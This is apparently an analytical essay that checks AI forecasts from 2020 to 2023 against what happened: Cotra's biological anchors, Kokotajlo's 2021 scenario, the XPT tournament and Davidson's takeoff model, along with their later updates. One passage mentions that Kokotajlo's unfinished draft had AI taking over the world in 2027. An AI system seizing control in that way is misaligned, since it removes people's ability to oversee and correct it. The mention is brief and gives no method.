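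The observed figures for spending and computation per dollar come from Epoch AI. The 10.7x total is based on training compute growing 3.6x a year, but Epoch AI measured 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. The 5x figure implies that effective compute has grown about 15x a year.

Up to 2025, Cotra's forecast of training compute was good, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low. Her date of 2050 also depended on spending growth slowing sharply after 2025, and one year is not enough to judge that.

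The projected date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, eleven orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon median. At 3.6x a year, developers would close that gap in about 20 years, by 2040. At 10.7x, they would close it in under 11 years, by 2031. Crox got a similar date, 2030, when he put Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model.

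### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown studied programs that label photographs from the ImageNet collection. They retrained leading models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across six models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year.

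Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI. She argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can measure how close a design is to being transformative. A general system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate further from the observed rate. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the gap between her 1.3x and the observed 3x came from the ImageNet rate, and the other 30% came from her adjustment.

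Alexander says the benchmark misled her because it was too easy. Progress on a task slows once researchers have found most of the available efficiency gains, while tasks at the frontier still leave much room for improvement. He says measured rates of progress can differ by a factor of ten for this reason.

Gundlach's group found that innovations such as the transformer save more computing power in larger training runs, so the size of the experiments may also have mattered. AlexNet used roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, about a billionth of Grok 4's total. The ImageNet study could therefore have been accurate for small image models but a poor guide to the largest language models.

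If so, someone correcting Cotra's forecast can't simply replace 1.3x with 3x through 2050, by which time she expected training runs to be growing much more slowly.

Cotra's rate was very probably too low for frontier language models, because it lies below Ho's entire interval of 2x to 50x a year (best guess 10x). The evidence for 3x in particular is much weaker.

### What the largest training runs have tested

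Cotra's distribution gave only a small probability that a run the size of Grok 4 would be enough with 2020 algorithms. For the lifetime anchor, half of the original probability lay below 10^27 FLOP. Her correction for what companies had already tried removed 30 percentage points, all from that half. The remaining 20 points are 29% of the corrected distribution, and with a weight of 5% they add about 1.4 points to the combined forecast. A rougher calculation, which treats the other distributions as bell curves, adds between one and two points for the short-horizon anchor and less than one for the rest. The combined forecast therefore puts about 4% of its probability below 10^27 FLOP and about 3% below the compute used to train Grok 4.

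If algorithmic improvements tripled the efficiency of training each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training compute was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's inputs implied that developers would reach that level around 2030, the year by which she gave transformative AI an 8% chance. On this measure, developers had covered about 8% of her distribution over compute requirements by 2025, five years ahead of her schedule.

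The uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes a much bigger difference here than any doubt about the size of the run:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Highest anchor median it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | None |
| 1.3x | 2 × 10^27 | None |
| 2x | 1.6 × 10^28 | Lifetime |
| 3x | 1.2 × 10^29 | Lifetime |
| 10x | 5 × 10^31 | Short horizon |
| 50x | 1.6 × 10^35 | Medium horizon |

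By Ho's best guess, Grok 4 had more effective compute than the short-horizon anchor required. At the upper end of his interval, it had also passed the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely. Showing that a particular anchor has failed requires knowing how much algorithms have improved, and researchers can't yet estimate that to within several orders of magnitude.

By December 2026 no AI system had made the economy grow ten times faster. If developers had covered 3% or 8% of the distribution by then, Cotra's model gave a probability of more than 90% that no system would have done so, so its absence is very weak evidence against her model. It is stronger evidence against the view of anyone who was confident in the lifetime anchor. More large training runs will test the low end of the distribution. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected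 ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Impressive models that fall short of transforming the economy don't confirm the forecast either, because Cotra said little about what AI would be able to do along the way. In 2020 she thought the best models should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. She later admitted that this comparison was hard to apply, since nobody knows how well a mouse would write code if people had bred it to do so.

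Alexander argues that the anchor based on a horizon of seconds has already failed, because AI systems could do tasks that take people hours. But he confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each piece of training data, while the time horizons he cites measure the length of the tasks that a finished model can do. Cotra's short-horizon anchor allowed for models that train on short tasks and then manage longer ones. If models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can do tasks that take people hours, that looks more like support for the anchor than evidence against it.

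### Objections to the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He didn't think the amount of computation used by the brain or by evolution was much of a guide to what an artificial system needs. He also expected new ideas that nobody could represent as a steady yearly gain in efficiency, in the same way that a trend in engine power wouldn't have shown when people would build the first aeroplane. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first.

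Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She hadn't claimed that developers would build transformative AI in any particular way, and her compute estimates were only one input into a view about dates. This is a fair description of her report, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's doubt that the anchors contain useful information, and a forecast with a median of 2050 depends on them containing some.

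The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that the complicated model's results came mostly from the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. If they do so for long enough, even the computation needed to repeat evolution becomes affordable. In a rough check using Cotra's inputs, effective compute for the medium-horizon anchor grows by about twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2050, with nearly six coming from spending, between three and four from cheaper chips, and three from better algorithms. After 2050, though, spending grows only as fast as the economy, and algorithms have reached their limit for most of the anchors. The rise from 46% in 2050 to 78% in 2100 therefore depends mainly on cheaper chips, so the objection is much stronger against the later figure.

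Nostalgebraist also mentioned that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers, and this passing remark turned out to be the more important point.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data by then. He also thought the model was overconfident, because Cotra used a probability distribution for the computation needed but single values for yearly rates of change, such as the fall in chip prices. A small error in a yearly rate compounds over decades. If Cotra had spread her estimate of algorithmic progress over even 1.2x to 3x a year, she would have given more probability to early dates.

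### The 2026 debate

Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten is the fullest defence of the model. He concedes that its forecast of the 2050s now looks too late and that a single bad parameter can ruin a forecast. But he thinks the structure was sound, because progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come from more computation. He also argues that no new paradigm of the sort Yudkowsky predicted has replaced deep learning. He sees one relevant break in the trends, around 2024, when developers began to use much more computation to generate models' answers, but he considers it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

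He also defends the odd collection of anchors, saying that the high and low ones roughly cancel out and that the forecast barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept.

Critics replied on the forum LessWrong that the break of 2024 was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. If models improved anyway, training compute no longer measured what Cotra had used it to measure. Others answered that the gain from longer computation was limited, because a model that computes for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

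Cotra's model can count this change as algorithmic progress if longer reasoning lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. But a category that can include any improvement after the fact doesn't help much in predicting the next one. The critics have the better argument on this point, even if long reasoning is a much smaller break from earlier methods than the invention of the aeroplane was.

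They also objected to the claim that the anchors cancel out. If an economist arrived at a forecast of 2.5% growth by balancing the Second Coming against the arrival of generous aliens, the offsetting extremes wouldn't reassure anyone, and people would question the rest of the economist's work. The critics thought that the nematodes, which account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, should have raised similar doubts about Cotra's method.

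The comparison is unfair to the medium-horizon anchor, which rests on measurements of brains and neural networks, not on assumptions about worms. But the anchors don't offset one another for early dates, which matter most for near-term planning. The 8% probability for 2030 comes mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together had only 25% of the weight. Moving weight from the evolution anchor to the short-horizon one would change the median only modestly but would considerably raise the chance of an early date.

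Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet soon after she published it, changing each parameter to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. He regards his later forecasts as building on hers. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing the inputs to match what they already believe. Kokotajlo agreed that intuition played a large part, but said working with the model had also changed his intuitions.

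The spreadsheet made Kokotajlo and Cotra state where they disagreed, which was mostly about how much computation a transformative model would need. It gave them no way to settle the question, and six years of larger training runs haven't settled it, so either of them could be right.

Some defenders say it is too early to call Cotra's date wrong, because it was for an economy growing at 30% a year, a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. One of them still put the median date for growth that fast at around 2045.

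## A scenario and a forecasting tournament, 2021 and 2022

Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy, but said little about what it would do before then. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, described those years in a story called *What 2026 looks like*. Between June and October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered precisely worded questions with numbers and probabilities. The story and the tournament both produced forecasts of what the largest training runs would cost and what AI would be able to do, and the dates for many of these have passed.

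### A story written one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could think of, then took it as given and wrote 2023, continuing year by year to 2026. He thought most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is not how real events unfold. He admitted that he had made up many details, that some seemed implausible to him even as he wrote them, and that he expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

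A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 35 claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8^35, or about 1 in 2,500. It makes more sense to ask how many came true, and which ones. These are among the easier claims to check:

- In 2022, chatbots are "fun to talk to but erratic", and people pay for them anyway.
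- In 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost "hundreds of millions of dollars to train". Revenue covers that cost "within a year or so".
- In 2024, "We don't see anything substantially bigger", and the largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. AI helps to spread much of the political material on American social media.
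- In 2025, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and developers let models run longer before they answer.
- In 2026, AI assistants finally work, and hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots. Various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but the rules are "patchwork" and often poorly enforced.

Kokotajlo based his cost figures on Cotra's. He expected chips and algorithms to improve about 50% faster in the near term than she had forecast, and companies to spend slightly less. By 2025 in his story, a dollar buys ten times as much computation as in 2020, and training a given model takes a tenth as much computation, so a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million.

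Each of those tenfold gains is about 1.6x a year. Chips improved almost that fast, at about 1.5x a year. But if algorithmic progress was 3x a year, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 240 over the five years. Kokotajlo had underestimated algorithmic progress, as Cotra had, though by less.

### How the story compares with events

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades every statement about 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as a prediction.

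| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Sum of the three years | Total as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

The published totals don't add up. A reader suggested that the grand total should be 37, but 19, 9 and 7 make 35. Elsewhere the grader mentions recording 33 predictions, the sum of the published 19, 8 and 6, so the mistake may be in the yearly figures rather than the grand total. Either way, slightly more than half of the claims were right and about a fifth were wrong.

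The grades are rough because the grader spent about an hour on the whole set, less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition. Some grades changed after comments from Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

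The grader also rated each claim's difficulty, because easy predictions can inflate a score. The three most impressive predictions were that revenue would cover training costs, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The revenue claim was right if "training costs" means the cost of the final training run. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was earning more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million. But the final run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went on the final runs of models it released. The claim is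 much harder to defend if "training costs" includes all of this research.

The scenario's compute figure was very accurate for released models. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and had 405 billion parameters, so it closely resembles the largest model in the scenario.

But OpenAI was probably already training something bigger. It spent about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5. If rental prices had fallen at the usual rate since 2021, a dollar bought about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024. Half of the $500 million would then have paid for about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times Kokotajlo's figure. So his claim that developers would stop building bigger models in 2024 holds for the models people could use that year,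 but probably not for the training runs under way.

Kokotajlo may also have got the amount of compute right partly by luck. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $500 million, which matches the "hundreds of millions" in his story. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Gemini 1.0 Ultra at only $30 million. If he started from a budget and converted it into FLOP, he overestimated both the budget and the price of computation, and the two errors cancelled out.

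The claims about business and society were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected that by 2024 excitement about AI would fade, chatbots would gain users more slowly, and new factories would start to relieve the chip shortage. The grader found only seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Some events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, and that an AI system first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy that year, three years earlier than in the story.

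Kokotajlo reviewed the story in the 2026 interview and was pleased with his account of how AI systems would develop. He had expected developers to train text predictors to hold conversations, then to write notes to themselves while working towards an answer, and then to work in groups he called "bureaucracies", in which models call on one another and check each other's work. Developers now call the notes "chain of thought" and the groups "agent frameworks". He said he had just asked what the obvious next step was each time, and that he had been lucky with the exact years. If anything, he had been too cautious about chatbots, which now have more than a billion users.

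He was right about the agents but wrong about how developers would build them. He expected developers to train language models on games, beginning with Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He also expected AI assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks a rough calculation would have shown that processing the video costs too much for the revenue it would bring in.

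Kokotajlo's clearest miss was on propaganda. In his story, by 2026 the internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, and a Christian group has built its own email, social network and payment system. Nothing that extreme happened. He had extrapolated from technology companies' early use of moderation to influence political debate, and he suggested that they had since lost interest in it. He was less sure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thought its effect might be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing. His prediction of patchwork regulation is too vague to earn him much credit, since almost any mix of national laws would fit it.

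Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long it takes to build things in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that chip factories were the only such case in his story. One case can't show whether Collier is right in general, but forecasts of ever-larger training runs depend on building those factories.

It is hard to say how much of Kokotajlo's success was skill, because there is little to compare it with. In 2021 he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story that they had written that year and that had proved more accurate. The grader compared his predictions with those of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness against Kokotajlo's 1.43, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. People also pay more attention to an old story when it turns out well, so this one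 may not be typical of what the method produces.

The story also stops just before its most dramatic part. Kokotajlo later explained that his median date for advanced AI was about 2029 when he wrote the story, and that in his unfinished draft AI takes over the world in 2027. He wanted this on record because many readers who expected such AI to be decades away had found the published years plausible. The grades therefore show how well he foresaw the products and training runs of the early 2020s, but they are much weaker evidence of whether his planned ending was likely.

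### The tournament's forecast of training costs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI or other risks to humanity. Participants made forecasts, exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their answers. The tournament offered incentives for both accuracy and persuasive explanations. It closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

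For one question, participants predicted the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to Hadshar, the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was only $70 million.

How wrong this forecast was depends on how one calculates training costs. Epoch AI counts electricity and the share of the hardware's value that a training run uses up. *Charted*, a chart shared by the Italian coworking company Nana Bianca, gives much higher figures for the same models, probably because its figures reflect the price of renting the chips.

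| Model | Release | Epoch AI's estimate | Estimate in Nana Bianca's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $30 million | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | $50 million | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | $30 million | $107 million |

On Epoch AI's figures, the superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of only 1.4, and the experts' estimate was slightly too high. On the higher figures, the superforecasters' estimate was too low by a factor of 5.5. Kokotajlo's "hundreds of millions" was several times too high on Epoch AI's figures and about right on the higher ones.

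But the question also covered unreleased models. If OpenAI did most of the training for GPT-4.5 before the end of 2024, the largest run probably cost several hundred million dollars, around ten times the superforecasters' median. Outsiders could easily miss such a run. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, but didn't announce it until the following March. The most expensive run had therefore already cost more than $35 million before the forecasters submitted their final answers.

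Hadshar couldn't tell whether the forecasters had overlooked unreleased models, misunderstood the question or disagreed that unreleased runs would be larger. Cotra thought unreleased runs probably cost two to eight times as much as public ones. Applying that range to $35 million gives $70 million to $280 million, so the gap between unreleased and public runs could account for most of the error.

The teams' written arguments suggest other causes. Low forecasts mostly came from people who multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years. Others noted that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, or suspected that companies had recently been spending to show off and would soon stop. People with higher forecasts started from what large companies could afford and assumed that they would scale up quickly.

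Some forecasters also cited Carey's calculation that OpenAI's 2018 trend of 11.5x growth a year would soon become unaffordable. Carey was right, but growth could continue at a slower rate. Epoch AI finds that spending on training large-scale models has grown 2.4x a year, a rate companies could afford for much longer.

Another argument was based on Chinchilla, the Google DeepMind model that had shown the value of training on more data. One team reasoned that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would run short of text, so GPT-4 probably wouldn't be much larger than Chinchilla. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 36 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. The team was right that developers had been making models too big for their data, but it underestimated how much more data and computation they would use.

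The forecasts for later years fared worse. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, even under the accounting method most favorable to the superforecasters. The experts initially expected much higher spending in 2030, but they lowered their forecasts as they discussed the question during the tournament, moving further from the truth.

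Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views about threats to humanity. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

### The superforecasters' figures in Cotra's model

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute also replaced Cotra's figures for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress in her biological anchors model with the superforecasters' answers. They kept her estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need. The low and high columns use the ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges, with every input moved in the same direction.

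| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2024 | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| Years for spending to double | 11.2 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 7.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Years for the computation needed to halve | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Chance that enough computation is affordable by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| By 2050 | 7% | 20% | 32% |
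| By 2100 | 31% | 60% | 71% |
| Median date for transformative AI | after 2100 | about 2090 | about 2065 |

Using the median answers moves the date from Cotra's 2050 to about 2090. Slow growth in spending accounts for more of the change than any other input. By the superforecasters' figures, a developer in 2050 could afford about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what Cotra's inputs implied.

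Their answers also proved too low within three years. Developers reached the size of Grok 4's training run in 2025, but would have reached it in about 2036 if spending and chip prices had followed the median forecasts.

Part of the difference again comes from the wording. The question about chips was about the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra's revised figure included company discounts. The wording doesn't explain the slow growth in spending.

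The superforecasters came closer than Cotra to the observed rate of algorithmic progress for language models. They expected the computation needed to halve every 1.6 years, an improvement of about 1.5x a year, whereas she had assumed at most 1.4x. But their question was only about ImageNet, so they had no reason to lower the rate as Cotra had, and that may be the only reason their forecast was closer.

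When asked directly, the superforecasters gave forecasts of their own that were more skeptical than the date of 2090 suggests. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The superforecasters evidently rejected other parts of Cotra's argument too, such as her estimate of how much computation is enough, or the claim that having it would lead to such rapid growth.

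Their direct answers also warrant some caution, because they gave a 3% probability of growth above 15% by 2100, which is lower than their probability for 2070, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100.

### Benchmarks and simple trends

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how well AI would do on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. They also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students from around the world. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

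The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes clearly aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores and two of the questions were about mathematics. If they were independent, they would favour the domain experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they are really one surprise about language models, the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1, which is still a reason to give the experts more weight on AI, but a much weaker one.

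Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had found a similar error in an experiment that began in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the results fell in "the far right tail" of their predictions. Well-calibrated forecasters should rarely see results that far out, so these forecasters had been too confident as well as too pessimistic. The XPT forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, so the mistake wasn't peculiar to one group, though results on the same benchmark are weaker evidence than results on two different ones would be.

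The XPT forecasters were pessimistic about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air in amounts at least 30 times greater than the machines actually removed.

Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved. On those, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

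This result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions suited simple rules. Some asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and others about quantities that change slowly. The result also doesn't show that extending a trend would have worked for AI spending, where the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. In 2022 someone could have extended the flat $10 million of recent years, OpenAI's doubling every 3.4 months, or the doubling about every six months that Sevilla's group had just measured. The first would have given a figure much too low and the second a figure far too high. The third was close to what happened, but a forecaster had to know the data well enough to choose it.

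## Two compute-based models of 2023

Cotra and the superforecasters treated spending, chip prices and algorithms as separate trends. Two models from 2023 each changed one part of that method. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy modeled AI as speeding up the trends once it could do some of the work. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI kept the separate trends but estimated how much computation is enough from a scaling law instead of a comparison with the brain.

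### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of people's cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, a period he called takeoff. Like Cotra, he assumed that enough computation would produce such AI even with 2020 algorithms. His best guess was 10^36 FLOP for AGI, which he defined as AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional, and 10^32 FLOP for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Developers would therefore have to increase effective compute by four orders of magnitude during takeoff.

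Davidson acknowledged in the summary that Open Philanthropy published that the evidence for the size of this gap is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, or about five orders of magnitude. Human brain sizes suggested about two orders of magnitude. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large might add 120 points. But that comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, whereas a program can be excellent at some tasks and useless at others. Davidson thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

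The model moves forward in small steps of time. At each step it multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks AI can do. That share then affects the next step in two ways:

- **Research.** If AI does a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up by at least 1/(1 − x). Plentiful AI labour adds more, but the remaining human tasks limit the total to about 1/(1 − x)^3. At 20% automation the speed-up is between 1.25x and 2x, and at 50% it is between 2x and 8x.
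- **Investment.** When AI can automate 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year, investors "wake up". The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and spending on research grows faster too.

With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five years if it helps. He also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. Their median takeoff was three years. Their median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave with the same compute requirements. The simulations gave a 10% probability of full automation by 2029.

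A single run of Davidson's model with his best guesses gave 2044. He also let an AI model make up for a smaller training run by computing for longer when it answers, because OpenAI had found that picking the best of 100 answers improved results on mathematics problems as much as using a model 30 times larger. This brought the date forward by about five years, which is probably why later writers give 2040 as the original date from Davidson's model.

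### Recognising partial automation

Unlike Cotra, Davidson described the years before the final milestone. The table shows how fast three quantities grow in his simulations, using medians.

| Years before full automation | World output doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Computation per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
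| 2 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

These signs now give conflicting estimates of how close full automation is. If algorithms improve 3x a year, their efficiency doubles every seven or eight months, a pace the model predicted less than two years before full automation. But world output is still growing at around 3% a year, which the model predicted about ten years before full automation. The most likely explanation is that Davidson's starting rate of algorithmic improvement was too low. He followed Cotra in assuming that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, although most measurements gave one to two years. Output also rises later than the model predicts, because the model leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI.

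The 20% milestone is hard to observe. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could adapt their work within a year by making it a priority, and there are enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. A task counts even if nobody has automated it yet. If organisations automated everywhere it was profitable, AI at the 20% level would add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

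AI companies' revenue therefore gives only a rough lower limit. From revenue of under $100 billion a year in 2023, Davidson inferred that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks. A better test would be to sample tasks in proportion to pay, give some firms a year to hand them over to AI, and count how many they could. Faster AI research would be indirect evidence, since Davidson expected it to speed up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 by the time AI could automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

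Judging the model by effective compute is also inconclusive, because the result depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to have improved. With Davidson's best guesses, the model's code has AI automating no tasks below 10^30 FLOP, 5% at about 4 × 10^30 and 10% at about 1.4 × 10^31. If algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020, Grok 4 falls below 10^30, and the model implies that it can't automate anything. That is clearly too low for systems that do programming tasks lasting hours. If the rate is 10x a year, the model implies that Grok 4 can automate between 10% and 20% of tasks.

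### The 2025 update

In 2025 an update on the forum LessWrong made two changes to Davidson's model. The first replaced his growth rates with Epoch AI's. Each year, training compute now grew 4x to 5x and algorithms improved 3x, which together increased effective compute about 12x.

The second change lowered the compute needed for full automation. The update's author guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP. Extending Davidson's curve downwards gives a gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation. About 5.3 of those orders remain after 2.5%, so full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

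| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| With the lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |
| Average of three scenarios built on both changes | 2030 |

The three scenarios put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. They differ in how much AI could already automate, how large the gap is and how soon growth slows.

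The first change rests on measurements, though those for algorithms are uncertain, while the second is mostly a guess. Its author cited tests in which late-2024 models, given about four hours' worth of work, matched human researchers on machine-learning tasks, but no test can show what percentage of all research such a result represents. The guess also concerned AI research, which Davidson expected AI to automate before the rest of the economy. Using it to set the requirement for the whole economy therefore makes the date too early. The author estimated the lag at one or two years but expected other simplifications to offset some of the error.

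The update puts growth in effective compute in Davidson's original model at 2.5x a year. The 3.6x a year that Astral Codex Ten reports is for Cotra's model. Both models had algorithms improving at about 1.25x to 1.3x a year, so the difference comes from training compute, which grew 2.8x a year in that account of Cotra's forecast but only about doubled each year in Davidson's initial settings. After the wake-up in Davidson's model, growth in effective compute rises to about 5x a year, then falls back to about 2.5x when the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. Even the 5x rate is less than half of what Epoch AI had measured before any investment boom of the kind Davidson described.

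The update's central scenario also describes the end of each year. For 2025 it predicted that:

- Anthropic would reach its third AI safety level, for models that might substantially help people cause catastrophes. In May 2025 the company applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.
- Leading AI companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold. OpenAI's reported revenue grew about 3.5x, from $3.7 billion to $13 billion, so this was right, near the bottom of the range.
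- OpenAI would release its o4 reasoning model. It released only a small version under that name, then moved on to GPT-5.
- AI would be able to automate about 10% of AI research tasks. Nobody has a measurement that could settle this.

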